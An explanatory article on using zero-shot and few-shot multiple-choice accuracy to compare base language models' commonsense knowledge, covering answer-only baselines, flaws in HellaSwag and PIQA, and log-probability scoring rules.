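# Zero-shot and few-shot accuracy as a way to compare what pretrained language models know

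## What zero-shot and few-shot accuracy measure

A pretrained language model, or base model, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers make chat assistants by training a base model further on instructions and conversations. Before doing so, they want to know which of several base models has learned more from its training text, and one thing they look for is common sense. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes common sense as the implicit knowledge of everyday situations that people share, such as that a car is heavier than an apple, that someone who receives a gift will probably be happy, and that cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake.

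To compare two models, researchers usually give both the same multiple-choice questions and count the correct answers. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the prompt, the text given to the model, contains no solved examples. Few-shot accuracy is the share it answers correctly when the prompt includes a few solved examples before each question. Neither setting changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

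### From next-token prediction to an exam answer

A base model can only continue a text. For any text x it gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a string of tokens gives the probability of the whole string:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum, called the log-probability, is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a likelier string. To test a model on a multiple-choice question, the tester writes each option as a continuation of the question and takes the one with the highest log-probability as the model's answer.

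Hoffmann and colleagues give an example from Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays everyone's expenses. The question is how you would describe Tracy, and the options are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". Because a base model continues text, they turn the question into an unfinished sentence, "Tracy is", and score each option as its ending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Tracy is" the model gives "giving" a probability of 0.004 and "selfish" 0.002, while "very" gets 0.05 and "generous" after it 0.2. Then "very generous" has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6, against −5.5 for "giving" and −6.2 for "selfish", so the tester records "very generous" as the model's answer. Hoffmann and colleagues also divide each log-probability by the option's number of tokens, which is one of several scoring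 rules. "Giving" arguably describes Tracy just as well, but only one option can count as correct.

The same item can take three forms. In the answer-only form, the model scores each of the three options, such as "very generous", without the field trip description. The model has no sensible way to choose here, so accuracy well above guessing means that the wording of the options hints at the correct answer. The zero-shot form gives the field trip description, then "Tracy is" and the option. The one-example form adds a solved item before this, in which Allen pushed Kitty into the elevator and the answer is that Kitty is angry.

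On the 1,954 validation questions of Social IQa, where guessing yields 33.3%, Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 36.3% in the answer-only form and 50.2% zero-shot. Its score stayed at 50.2% with one solved example, then rose to 55.3% with ten and 57.5% with sixty-four. Including the situation and the question therefore added about fourteen points, which is roughly what the test is meant to measure. The solved examples added another seven, though they gave the model no information about the situation it was asked about. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this gain to the less natural text of Social IQa, where examples help show the model what the task expects. Few-shot accuracy therefore reflects both what a model has stored and how well it picks up a format from its prompt.

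### Five sets of questions

Besides Social IQa, four benchmarks are often used in these comparisons. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can tell what happens next. Each question gives a short description, such as one of a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is dodging its bath, and four possible endings. The descriptions and true endings come from video captions and WikiHow articles. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that a trained classifier had trouble telling from true ones.

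*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers physical common sense. Each question pairs an everyday goal with two proposed ways of reaching it, which often differ by only a word or two. For example, one option for making an outdoor pillow is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a tin can. Bisk and colleagues showed their question writers pages from the do-it-yourself site instructables.com to get them thinking beyond the obvious kitchen and garage tools.

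*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses sentences with a blank that one of two names fills. In one example, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must choose who had less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" flips the answer. The dataset's creators asked for such pairs about both people and objects, though their filtering later removed one half of some pairs. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has the shortest answers, 1.5 tokens on average. Workers wrote its questions so that only one of several related concepts from ConceptNet, a large graph of linked everyday concepts, is the answer. One question is where on a river you could hold out a cup to catch water; "waterfall" is right, while "bridge" and "valley" are among the wrong options. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) has questions about people's motives,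 their feelings and what they will do next.

| Benchmark | Options | Guessing | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25.0% | 95.6% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50.0% | 94.9% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20.0% | 88.9% |

Raw percentages can't be compared directly across rows because the benchmarks have different chance levels. A model at 60% is ten points above guessing on PIQA and forty above it on CommonsenseQA. The human scores for HellaSwag and PIQA are probably higher than one ordinary person would get. Zellers and colleagues took a majority vote of five crowd workers for HellaSwag, and Bisk and colleagues based the PIQA score on a majority vote among workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task. The human score for Social IQa comes from 900 sampled test questions; on 900 from the development set, people reached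 86.9%.

### Where the practice came from

All five benchmarks included thousands of training questions, and in each original paper the best result came from a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on those questions. On HellaSwag, that model was Google's BERT-Large, which scored 47.3%.

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) tested language models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems that later inspired WinoGrande. For the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", Trinh and Le replaced "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and had a language model trained on unlabelled text score both versions. Earlier systems, which used hand-built knowledge bases and supervised training, had reached 52.8%, barely above chance. An ensemble of fourteen language models reached 63.7%. Part of the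 improvement came from a special training corpus of web documents, chosen because their wording overlapped most with the test questions. Trinh and Le added no answers to the corpus, but choosing documents this way already made it hard to separate general knowledge from preparation for the test.

Talmor and colleagues adopted the idea within months for one of their baselines. They tried two versions, one that appended the answer to the question and one that reworded common question types as statements, so that a question about what is usually next to a door became "Wall is usually next to a door".

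OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, extended the idea to a much wider range of tasks. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), Wang, Roberts and colleagues credit the GPT-2 researchers with first showing that a large enough language model can perform many tasks without any supervised examples.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set the terms for this kind of evaluation. It separated four settings: fine-tuning, which changes the weights; few-shot, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt; one-shot, with a single example; and zero-shot, with only an instruction in plain language. The paper left open whether a model learns a task from the examples or only recognises a pattern it met in training. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 78.9% zero-shot, 78.1%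 one-shot and 79.3% few-shot. The best fine-tuned system scored 85.6%, but GPT-3 beat a smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 75.4%, without any training on the task. Wang and colleagues observed that by 2022 most record-breaking language models were reported with only zero-shot and few-shot results.

### Why researchers leave the weights alone

Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores, but Hoffmann and colleagues give two reasons to do without it. After fine-tuning, it is hard to tell how much of a score reflects what the model learned in pretraining and how much reflects what it learned from the benchmark's training set. Labelled questions about common sense are also expensive to collect, because common sense has no natural boundary.

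The history of HellaSwag provides good evidence for the first reason. Its predecessor, SWAG, also asked models to choose among four endings, and BERT reached 86.7% on it after fine-tuning, close to human level. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, without the descriptions, and it still scored 74.8%. They concluded that BERT had largely learned to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones. A BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%. Comparing fine-tuned models on SWAG would therefore have mostly measured how fast they learn the quirks of SWAG.

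Collecting questions for a single benchmark can be fairly cheap. Talmor and colleagues put their cost at 33 cents a question, or about $4,000 for the 12,247 questions in CommonsenseQA. Expense is a stronger argument for zero-shot and few-shot testing when someone has to collect a new dataset for each kind of everyday knowledge, and Brown and colleagues stress this need to repeat the work for every task. Zero-shot testing is also convenient for developers because it needs no extra training run, so they can use it on dozens of partly trained models.

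Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-shot setting can be unfairly hard, because without examples even a person may not be able to tell what form the answer should take. Fine-tuning removes that ambiguity but also adds knowledge of the benchmark. Few-shot prompting is a compromise that shows the model example answers without changing its weights, though it still uses some labelled data. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues drew the examples from each benchmark's training set and, where they could, chose how many to use by trying several numbers on the development set.

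### What a higher score has to assume

When one model scores higher than another on these tests, people conclude that it has more common sense.

Tests of common sense can disagree about which of two models is better. *OLMES* (2024), a documented procedure from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for scoring base models, reports results for forty models, including two versions of Ai2's one-billion-parameter OLMo. The later version, OLMo-1B-0724, scores higher on HellaSwag (67.5% to 65.2%) and WinoGrande (62.9% to 59.3%). The two are level on PIQA. The later version scores lower on Social IQa (45.2% to 51.5%) and much lower on CommonsenseQA (42.4% to 62.2%). It is possible, but seems unlikely, that the model got better at guessing how a story continues while losing a third of what it knew about everyday objects. Some of the five tests may instead respond to things other than common sense, and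 the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

For the conclusion to hold, four things have to be true:

- The questions require common sense, so that a model cannot do well from the wording of the options alone.
- The procedure draws out what both models know equally well, and does not happen to suit one of them.
- The gap between the scores is larger than the noise in the test.
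- Neither model has seen the answers in its training text.

A model's zero-shot or few-shot accuracy can depend on the wording of the prompt and on whether benchmark questions appeared in its training text. Wang and colleagues warn that models can react strongly to a prompt's wording, which makes it difficult to tell a bad prompt from a weak model. The GPT-3 team tried to remove benchmark questions from their training text, but a bug in the filter left some in.

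### Who still uses these scores

The main users of zero-shot and few-shot accuracy are the people who build base models. Ai2 develops its models in the open, so its routine is easy to follow. *olmo-eval* (2026), the June announcement of Ai2's newest testing software, describes a loop in which every change to the data, architecture or training settings is followed by rerunning the benchmarks on each new checkpoint, a saved state of the model partway through training. Ai2 had built an evaluation suite called OLMES two years earlier because papers scored the same models on the same benchmarks in different ways, and claims about which model was best often could not be reproduced. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used OLMES to compare Ai2's base models with competitors'. To check that they had not tuned the model to the tests, the researchers kept a group of tasks out of their development decisions,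 and the gains largely carried over to those tasks.

Training a large model on each candidate mixture of training data would cost far too much, so developers train small models and assume that the best mixture for those will also be best for large ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, built a benchmark suite for these comparisons. They found that small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences between candidates are often hard to tell from noise. To address this, they averaged over groups of similar tasks, used substitute measures for the smallest models, and added questions to the noisy tasks or dropped those tasks.

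Outside Ai2, WinoGrande has remained a common benchmark for new models. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study built on reworded WinoGrande sentences, lists WinoGrande accuracies of 66.6% for Pythia 12B, 69.2% to 80.2% for Meta's Llama 2 models, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B, and, in the few-shot setting, 87.5% for GPT-4. OpenAI was still reporting a WinoGrande score for its flagship model in 2023.

Announcements of frontier models now rarely report scores on benchmarks such as PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The Olmo 3 report includes all three among the results for its base models. The main table for its flagship, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, has sixteen benchmarks but none of these. It covers competition mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, following instructions, expert-level science and chat. One likely reason is that buyers of such a model care more about code and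 long chains of reasoning. Another likely reason is that the strongest models are close to the highest scores they could get. People score 94% on WinoGrande and GPT-4 had already reached 87.5% in 2023, so the test could not separate the strongest models for much longer. Where these scores still guide decisions, they tend to be used to compare closely related models, such as two checkpoints or models trained on two data mixtures, and the differences are small.

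## Choosing questions that need common sense

A difference in accuracy of a point or two between two checkpoints is evidence about common sense only if the questions require it. The usual check is the answer-only baseline, in which the model scores the options without seeing the question. If the baseline's accuracy is above chance, the model could have answered some questions correctly without understanding the situation.

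### Running the answer-only baseline

The zero-shot test gives each option y a score s(y | x), where x is the question. The answer-only run uses the same model and scoring rule but leaves out the question, so each option's score is s(y). For the HellaSwag item about the woman, the bucket and the dog, the model scores each of the four endings on its own, including the correct one, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again".

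WinoGrande needs more care because its options are short names, which mean very little alone. Hoffmann and colleagues scored everything from the blank to the end of the sentence. In one item, a GPS and a map helped the speaker navigate home, and the speaker got lost when one of them "got turned off". The comparison is between "GPS got turned off" and "map got turned off". A model could get this one right without the rest of the sentence, because people don't switch off maps. The baseline measures the total effect of such items across a whole benchmark.

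They ran it on Gopher and on five smaller models trained on the same data, the smallest with 44 million parameters. The results for the two largest models, in percent, are:

| Benchmark | Guessing | 7.1B, answer-only | 7.1B, zero-shot | 280B, answer-only | 280B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 50.4 | 69.5 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 70.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.9 | 48.1 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
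| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

When models are given only the answer options and not the question, their scores are close to guessing on WinoGrande and Social IQa. But Gopher beats guessing by 32 points on HellaSwag and by 23 on PIQA. Always picking the longest option did no better than guessing, so Gopher's advantage must come from something subtler than length.

The answer-only baseline also depends on the model. On HellaSwag it starts at 25.8% for the 44-million-parameter model and rises with every increase in size, while on WinoGrande it stays between 48.5% and 52.4% with no trend. A model that has learned more about how people write is also better at picking out the option that a person wrote, so an answer-only score from an old paper can't replace a new run on the models being compared.

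### Subtracting the baseline

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend looking at the gap between zero-shot and answer-only accuracy. On PIQA, zero-shot accuracy rises from 77.4% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 80.5% for the 280-billion-parameter model, but answer-only accuracy rises about as much, from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gap is 7.4 points for the smaller model and 7.3 for the larger, so the whole gain could have come from the answer options alone, without any improvement in physical common sense. On WinoGrande, the larger model's zero-shot accuracy is 6.5 points higher and its answer-only accuracy is 1.6 points lower, so the gap grows from 12.2 to 20.3 points.

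The subtraction has problems of its own, though. Suppose a tester sorts the questions by whether the model gets them right with the question text and without it. Let b be the share it gets right only with the text and c the share it gets right only without. The questions that it gets right both times count equally in both accuracies and cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{zero-shot accuracy} - \text{answer-only accuracy} = b - c$$

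*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper about finding where an AI agent's run went wrong, uses the same identity and therefore reports losses alongside gains. A seven-point gap on PIQA could mean seven points gained and none lost, or twenty gained and thirteen lost. Totals like those in the table would be the same in both cases.

A higher baseline also leaves less room for the questions to improve accuracy. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scores 70.0% on PIQA without the questions, and including them adds 7.4 of the remaining 30.0 points, or 25%. For Gopher, they add 7.3 of the remaining 26.8 points, or 27%. Gopher is slightly ahead by this measure and level with the smaller model by plain subtraction. Both corrections are defensible and the difference between them is tiny, so PIQA gives no good evidence on whether Gopher has more physical common sense than a model a fortieth of its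 size.

The hardest assumption to check is that a model ignores the question if it can answer without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They used natural language inference, where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their fine-tuned model reached 70% accuracy with the second sentence alone and 91% with both. They then took items that a model could solve with simple cues and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one item, the first sentence has a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second has her riding it in a desert, which is a contradiction. In the edited first sentence, she sits on the ox in the Sahara, so the second sentence follows.

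A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old label. For five of the six kinds of label change on the main dataset, the model gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time, but when the right label changed from neutral to "follows", it did so only 42% of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt, and found that reliance on cues in part of the input depends on the task and the data. Neither result settles how much models rely on such cues in HellaSwag or PIQA, but together they show that the answer-only score should not be read as the share of answers a model got by relying on them.

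A model may even answer by reasoning from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models few-shot prompts that listed the lettered options but left out the question. They tested the models on HellaSwag, ARC (science questions) and MMLU (exam questions). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat always picking the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Meta's LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag.

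They then asked the models to write a question that would fit the options, and to answer it. Among 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right in this way, 43 of its invented questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43 meant the same as the original question. A model that works out what the examiner must have asked is doing something more impressive than spotting a typo. (It can only do this when it sees all the options at once, which is not the case in the Hoffmann version of the baseline.)

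PIQA may have a milder form of the same problem. Blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band is a bad plan for almost any goal, and a model needs some physical common sense to recognize that. So a high answer-only score on PIQA shows that the model often doesn't need the goal, though it may still need common sense.

### HellaSwag, item by item

Sorting the answers question by question avoids some of these difficulties. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) did this for all 10,042 validation questions of HellaSwag. They ran ten models on each question as written, with its text removed, and with "Lorem ipsum" filler in its place. Eight of the models have one to two billion parameters. The other two, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba and OLMo 2 from Ai2, have 32 billion and are instruction-tuned. Averaged over all runs, about 68% of predictions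 stayed the same without the question text.

Chizhov and colleagues take this to mean that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure well the ability it is said to measure. The 68% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with perfect common sense could read every question and get all of them right, yet also pick the right ending 62% of the time when it can't see the question. Its predictions would stay the same on 62% of the items, even though it used the question every time.

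Splitting the predictions into groups is more useful. Here are four of the models, in percent of all questions, with log-probability scoring except where noted:

| Model | Right both times | Right only with the question | Right only without it | Same wrong ending | Two different wrong endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 32 | 14 | 5 | 39 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43 | 19 | 4 | 26 | 7 |
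| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing a number | 45 | 41 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Of the questions that each model gets wrong without the context, Pythia gets 14 out of 63 (22%) right when given the context, Llama a little over a third, Qwen 62% and OLMo 2 68%. The larger models clearly make better use of the context on these questions, where it is needed, so surface cues don't explain all of the differences between the models' HellaSwag scores.

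The last row shows that the answer-only score depends on the procedure as well as on the benchmark and the model. In that run, the prompt listed the four endings by number and OLMo 2 replied with a number. Its accuracy with the question was 86%, against 87% under log-probability scoring, but its accuracy without the question was 50%, against 65%.

The clearest sign of a flaw in HellaSwag is the overlap between models. All ten got the same 18% of the questions right without seeing the text. If each model had kept its accuracy without the text but been right on a random set of questions, all ten would have been right together on fewer than one question in a thousand. Something in those endings leads every model to the same answer. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation because so many wrong answers stayed the same too.

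The researchers gave every item to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, along with the official answer and a list of possible faults. Gemini found typos or bad grammar in 24.1% of right endings, and in at least one wrong ending in 68.6% of items. In 85.1% of items, it marked at least one wrong ending as implausible, which the instructions defined as garbled or incoherent regardless of the question. One such ending, about replacing a car seat, recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Gemini also found more than one acceptable ending in 8.0% of items.

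To check these labels, two people annotated 100 of the same items. On implausible endings, Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% of items and with the other on 47%. The two people agreed with each other on only 40%, below the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. Readers evidently understood "implausible" differently, and a stricter reader might arrive at a figure far below 85.1%. The count of typos in wrong endings is more reliable, with each pair of annotators agreeing on 69% to 73% of items. An earlier check of 300 items by Edwin Chen found errors of any kind in 36%.

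Judging by the models' scores, the label seems to mark a real difference between items. Llama 3.2 1B gets 64% of the flagged items right and 62% of all items. Since 85% of items are flagged, its accuracy on the rest must be about 50%. HellaSwag is also easier when its wrong endings are poorly written.

Even so, Chizhov and colleagues concede that the right ending is still the most plausible one in the great majority of items, so the score still tells us something about what a model can do. They would choose a model using HellaSwag together with other benchmarks, not HellaSwag alone. This seems right, and the table above is better evidence for their concession than their 68% figure is for their criticism.

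### How filtering left traces

Zellers and colleagues selected HellaSwag's wrong endings by adversarial filtering. A language model first generates many candidate wrong endings for each context. In each round, the researchers split the dataset at random, train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replace the wrong endings in the other part that the classifier spots easily. They stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls. For HellaSwag, OpenAI's original GPT generated the endings and BERT-Large was the classifier, both from 2018.

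Crowd workers then saw the true ending mixed in with five generated ones. The researchers replaced generated endings that workers found realistic and kept the three that workers liked least. They needed this step because people had at first picked the true ending for the video captions only 60% of the time. But the step favored endings that people find absurd. These were also easier for BERT-Large, whose accuracy on the captions rose from 25.5% before the workers' checks to 51.7% on the final test set.

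Zellers and colleagues said they were looking for generated text that people find ridiculous but that the best models still can't tell from real text. Such text can be found only as long as models are worse than people at noticing absurdity. Once a model has a good sense of what people write, the absurdity that made the dataset easy for people makes it easy for the model too, even without the question.

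Length adds to the effect. The generated WikiHow endings average 41 tokens, against 13 for the captions, and Zellers and colleagues pointed out that this gives the generating model three times as many chances to make a detectable mistake. Gemini's labels are consistent with this, flagging implausible endings in 93.3% of the WikiHow items and 67.8% of the caption items.

The HellaSwag paper warned that future models might answer correctly by picking up spurious patterns. It proposed building a new version, written and filtered by the newest models, whenever that happened. Developers still use the 2019 version seven years later.

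### WinoGrande, PIQA and Global PIQA on the same checks

Chizhov and colleagues packaged their checks as a tool named BenCheck and ran it on three more benchmarks with Google's Gemma 3 12B. One of them, *Global PIQA* (2025), is a hand-built successor to PIQA for 141 language varieties, written by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. Its guidelines asked writers to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid absurd wrong ones. Where there were enough items, the organisers also removed those whose solutions differed much in length. The BenCheck results, in percent, are:

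| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question | Without it | Same prediction | Wrong options with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 58.8 | 60 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 34 |
| Global PIQA, English | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 15 |

Global PIQA has far fewer language errors than PIQA, but Gemma does even better on it without the question. The English set has only 100 items, so the five-point gap is about five questions. Careful writing removed the typos but did not make the goal necessary for choosing an answer. This fits the tin-can explanation that when each option spells out a whole plan, a bad plan can look bad whatever it is for. Global PIQA is still valuable for its main purpose of covering everyday knowledge in languages that otherwise have no such test.

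Only WinoGrande passes. Gemma's 58.9% on it is oddly low, given that the much older Gopher reached 71.1%, so BenCheck's way of scoring the sentences probably understates Gemma's accuracy and makes the gap between the two columns too small. The score without the question still agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found on six other models.

Sakaguchi and colleagues avoided machine-written options when they built the dataset, because a classifier could learn to recognise them. People wrote both sentences of each pair, and the options are two names that already appear in the text. A model that always prefers "Robert" to "Samuel" will get one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%. This does not fully rule out shortcuts, because about a third of the final questions have lost their partner, and the text after the blank can include the word that flips the answer. The researchers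 therefore had three workers check each question, and discarded those that a reader could solve from the words around the blank.

WinoGrande then applied its own filter, AfLite. It represented each sentence by the numbers that RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, computes for it, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of 10,000 questions. A question became a candidate for removal if the classifiers got it right at least 75% of the time when it was held out of training, and the filter removed up to 500 candidates per round. Of about 47,000 questions, 12,282 survived. HellaSwag's adversarial filtering rewrote items until BERT failed on them, while AfLite only removed questions, so it could not introduce new absurdities.

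A benchmark can pass the answer-only check and still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an extreme example built from natural language inference data. They copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the first sentence with the name of the label. A model that sees only the second sentence can't beat guessing, because that sentence appears with all three labels, but a model that sees both can read the answer from the first. In real data they found a smaller effect. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence let a classifier solve 15% of the examples it had missed with the second sentence alone.

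Early drafts of WinoGrande included questions that a model could answer by word association. In one pair, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model could solve both by matching "exciting" to the balls he loved and "dull" to the blocks he ignored. This shortcut depends on both halves of the sentence, so a test that showed the model only the answer choices would have missed it. WinoGrande's filtering algorithm, AfLite, caught this pair because its classifiers worked on whole sentences, though patterns that a 2019 model could not represent may have survived.

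Baselines cannot show how much of common sense a question set covers. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) criticises many question sets as ad hoc, with little sign of a formal theory of common sense behind them. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, which needs only a small part of common sense. Faults are also common beyond HellaSwag. According to Chizhov and colleagues, Ernest Davis's 2023 survey of more than 100 commonsense benchmarks found quality problems throughout.

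### Accepting, repairing or dropping a benchmark

A tester who wants to compare base models can put these checks together as follows.

1. Run the answer-only baseline on every model in the comparison, with the same scoring rule and prompt format as the real test. OLMo 2's fifteen-point swing between two formats is reason enough not to borrow someone else's figure.
2. If every model scores within a few points of guessing, as on WinoGrande and Social IQa, accept the benchmark, after reading some items for cues that span the question and the option. Nobody should assume that CommonsenseQA belongs in this group, since neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor BenCheck covered it.
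3. If some models score well above guessing, sort the answers into the five groups used for HellaSwag above and look at the items that several models solve without the question. Have two people read a sample separately and check how often they agree. Garbled wrong options are a reason to repair the item. If a wrong option is coherent but silly, the item may still test common sense, just without needing its question.
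4. To repair the benchmark, remove the items that most models solve without the question, and pick models for this job that are not in the comparison. Otherwise the filter will take the most points from whichever competitor helped to choose the items. Then count what is left. Taking out the 18% that all ten models solved leaves over 8,000 HellaSwag questions. Taking out everything that Gemini flagged as implausible leaves about 1,500, and Chizhov and colleagues warn that strict filtering would remove most of the captions and leave a narrow set of how-to tutorials.
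5. Report the answer-only score next to the ordinary one for any benchmark that stays in. If two models change places, or draw level, when the baseline comes off, leave that benchmark out of the decision between them. PIQA fails this test for the two largest models in the Gopher family. HellaSwag passes it for the same pair, with a gap that grows from 19.1 to 22.1 points, but about two-thirds of the 9.6-point rise in its headline score also appears when the model never sees the question.

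## Scoring each answer from the model's probabilities

All the Gopher accuracies so far came from scoring each option by its mean log-probability per token. Other researchers use other formulas, which can select a different answer from the same model's probabilities.

Such a formula is called a scoring rule. The rules below belong to the cloze formulation, in which the tester scores the full text of each option as a continuation of the question. (Listing the options under letters and scoring the letter is a different formulation, with its own problems.)

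### Four rules and one question

Take a question x and an option y with n tokens and c characters. The simplest score is the option's total log-probability:

$$\text{total}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Two other rules divide this by the option's length:

$$\text{token mean}(y) = \frac{\text{total}(y)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{character mean}(y) = \frac{\text{total}(y)}{c}$$

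The last rule, pointwise mutual information, compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral text u, such as the word "Answer:":

$$\text{mutual information}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid u)$$

Here is an invented item with three options. The highest score wins in each row.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 4 | 2 | |
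| Characters | 10 | 16 | 12 | |
| Total | −2.0 | −4.8 | −5.0 | A |
| Token mean | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.5 | B |
| Character mean | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.42 | A |
| Total without the question | −2.5 | −5.4 | −8.0 | |
| Mutual information | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | C |

Only one option can count as correct, so whether the model gets this question right depends entirely on which rule is used. The character mean picks the same option as the total here because A is a single long word. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often keep a common word whole however many letters it has, so A has few tokens but many characters.

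Option C scores highest on mutual information because the question makes it about twenty times as likely (e to the power 3.0), compared with only 1.6 times for A and 1.8 times for B. C is still the least likely of the three after the question.

### Short options and long options

Each token adds a negative log-probability to the total, so the total favors short answers. Dividing by length is meant to correct this, but it can favor long answers instead. Later tokens are usually easier to predict than the first ones because they have more text before them. A long answer has more of these easy tokens, which pull its mean closer to zero.

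Hoffmann and colleagues found that, under the token mean, longer answers tended to score higher on PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande, to varying degrees. They argue that this doesn't affect their results, because correct answers in these benchmarks are on average neither longer nor shorter than wrong ones. A model therefore can't gain points just by favoring long answers, but it could still lose points when a wrong option happens to be longer, and some models may lose more than others.

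*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) reports that dividing by length often over-corrects and favors longer answers. It proposes Bayesian accuracy, which starts from an explicit assumption about how likely each answer length is and then computes each option's probability. This rule needs no extra runs of the model, and it showed less length bias than either the total or the length-normalized score.

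### Surface form competition

Besides being long, a correct option can have a low probability because the model favors a valid answer that isn't on the list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a CommonsenseQA question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" is one of the wrong ones. Even a model that interprets the question correctly may put most of its probability on "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which are not listed. The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". The paper calls this surface form competition. A person choosing from the list doesn't have this problem, because "bathtub" isn't an option.

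Their remedy, domain conditional mutual information, divides the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a neutral text suited to the task. For CommonsenseQA the neutral text is "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is unlikely after the neutral text too, so the division removes most of the penalty for its rarity. They first tried dividing by the probability of each answer with no text before it, but these estimates varied wildly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to estimate the probability of isolated fragments.

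They compared the rules zero-shot on four sizes of GPT-3. The two commonsense benchmarks in the comparison gave opposite results, in percent:

| GPT-3 size | HellaSwag, total | HellaSwag, token mean | HellaSwag, mutual information | CommonsenseQA, total | CommonsenseQA, token mean | CommonsenseQA, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 34.5 | 41.4 | 34.2 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 44.7 |
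| 6.7B | 40.8 | 53.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 50.3 |
| 13B | 48.8 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 58.5 |
| 175B | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

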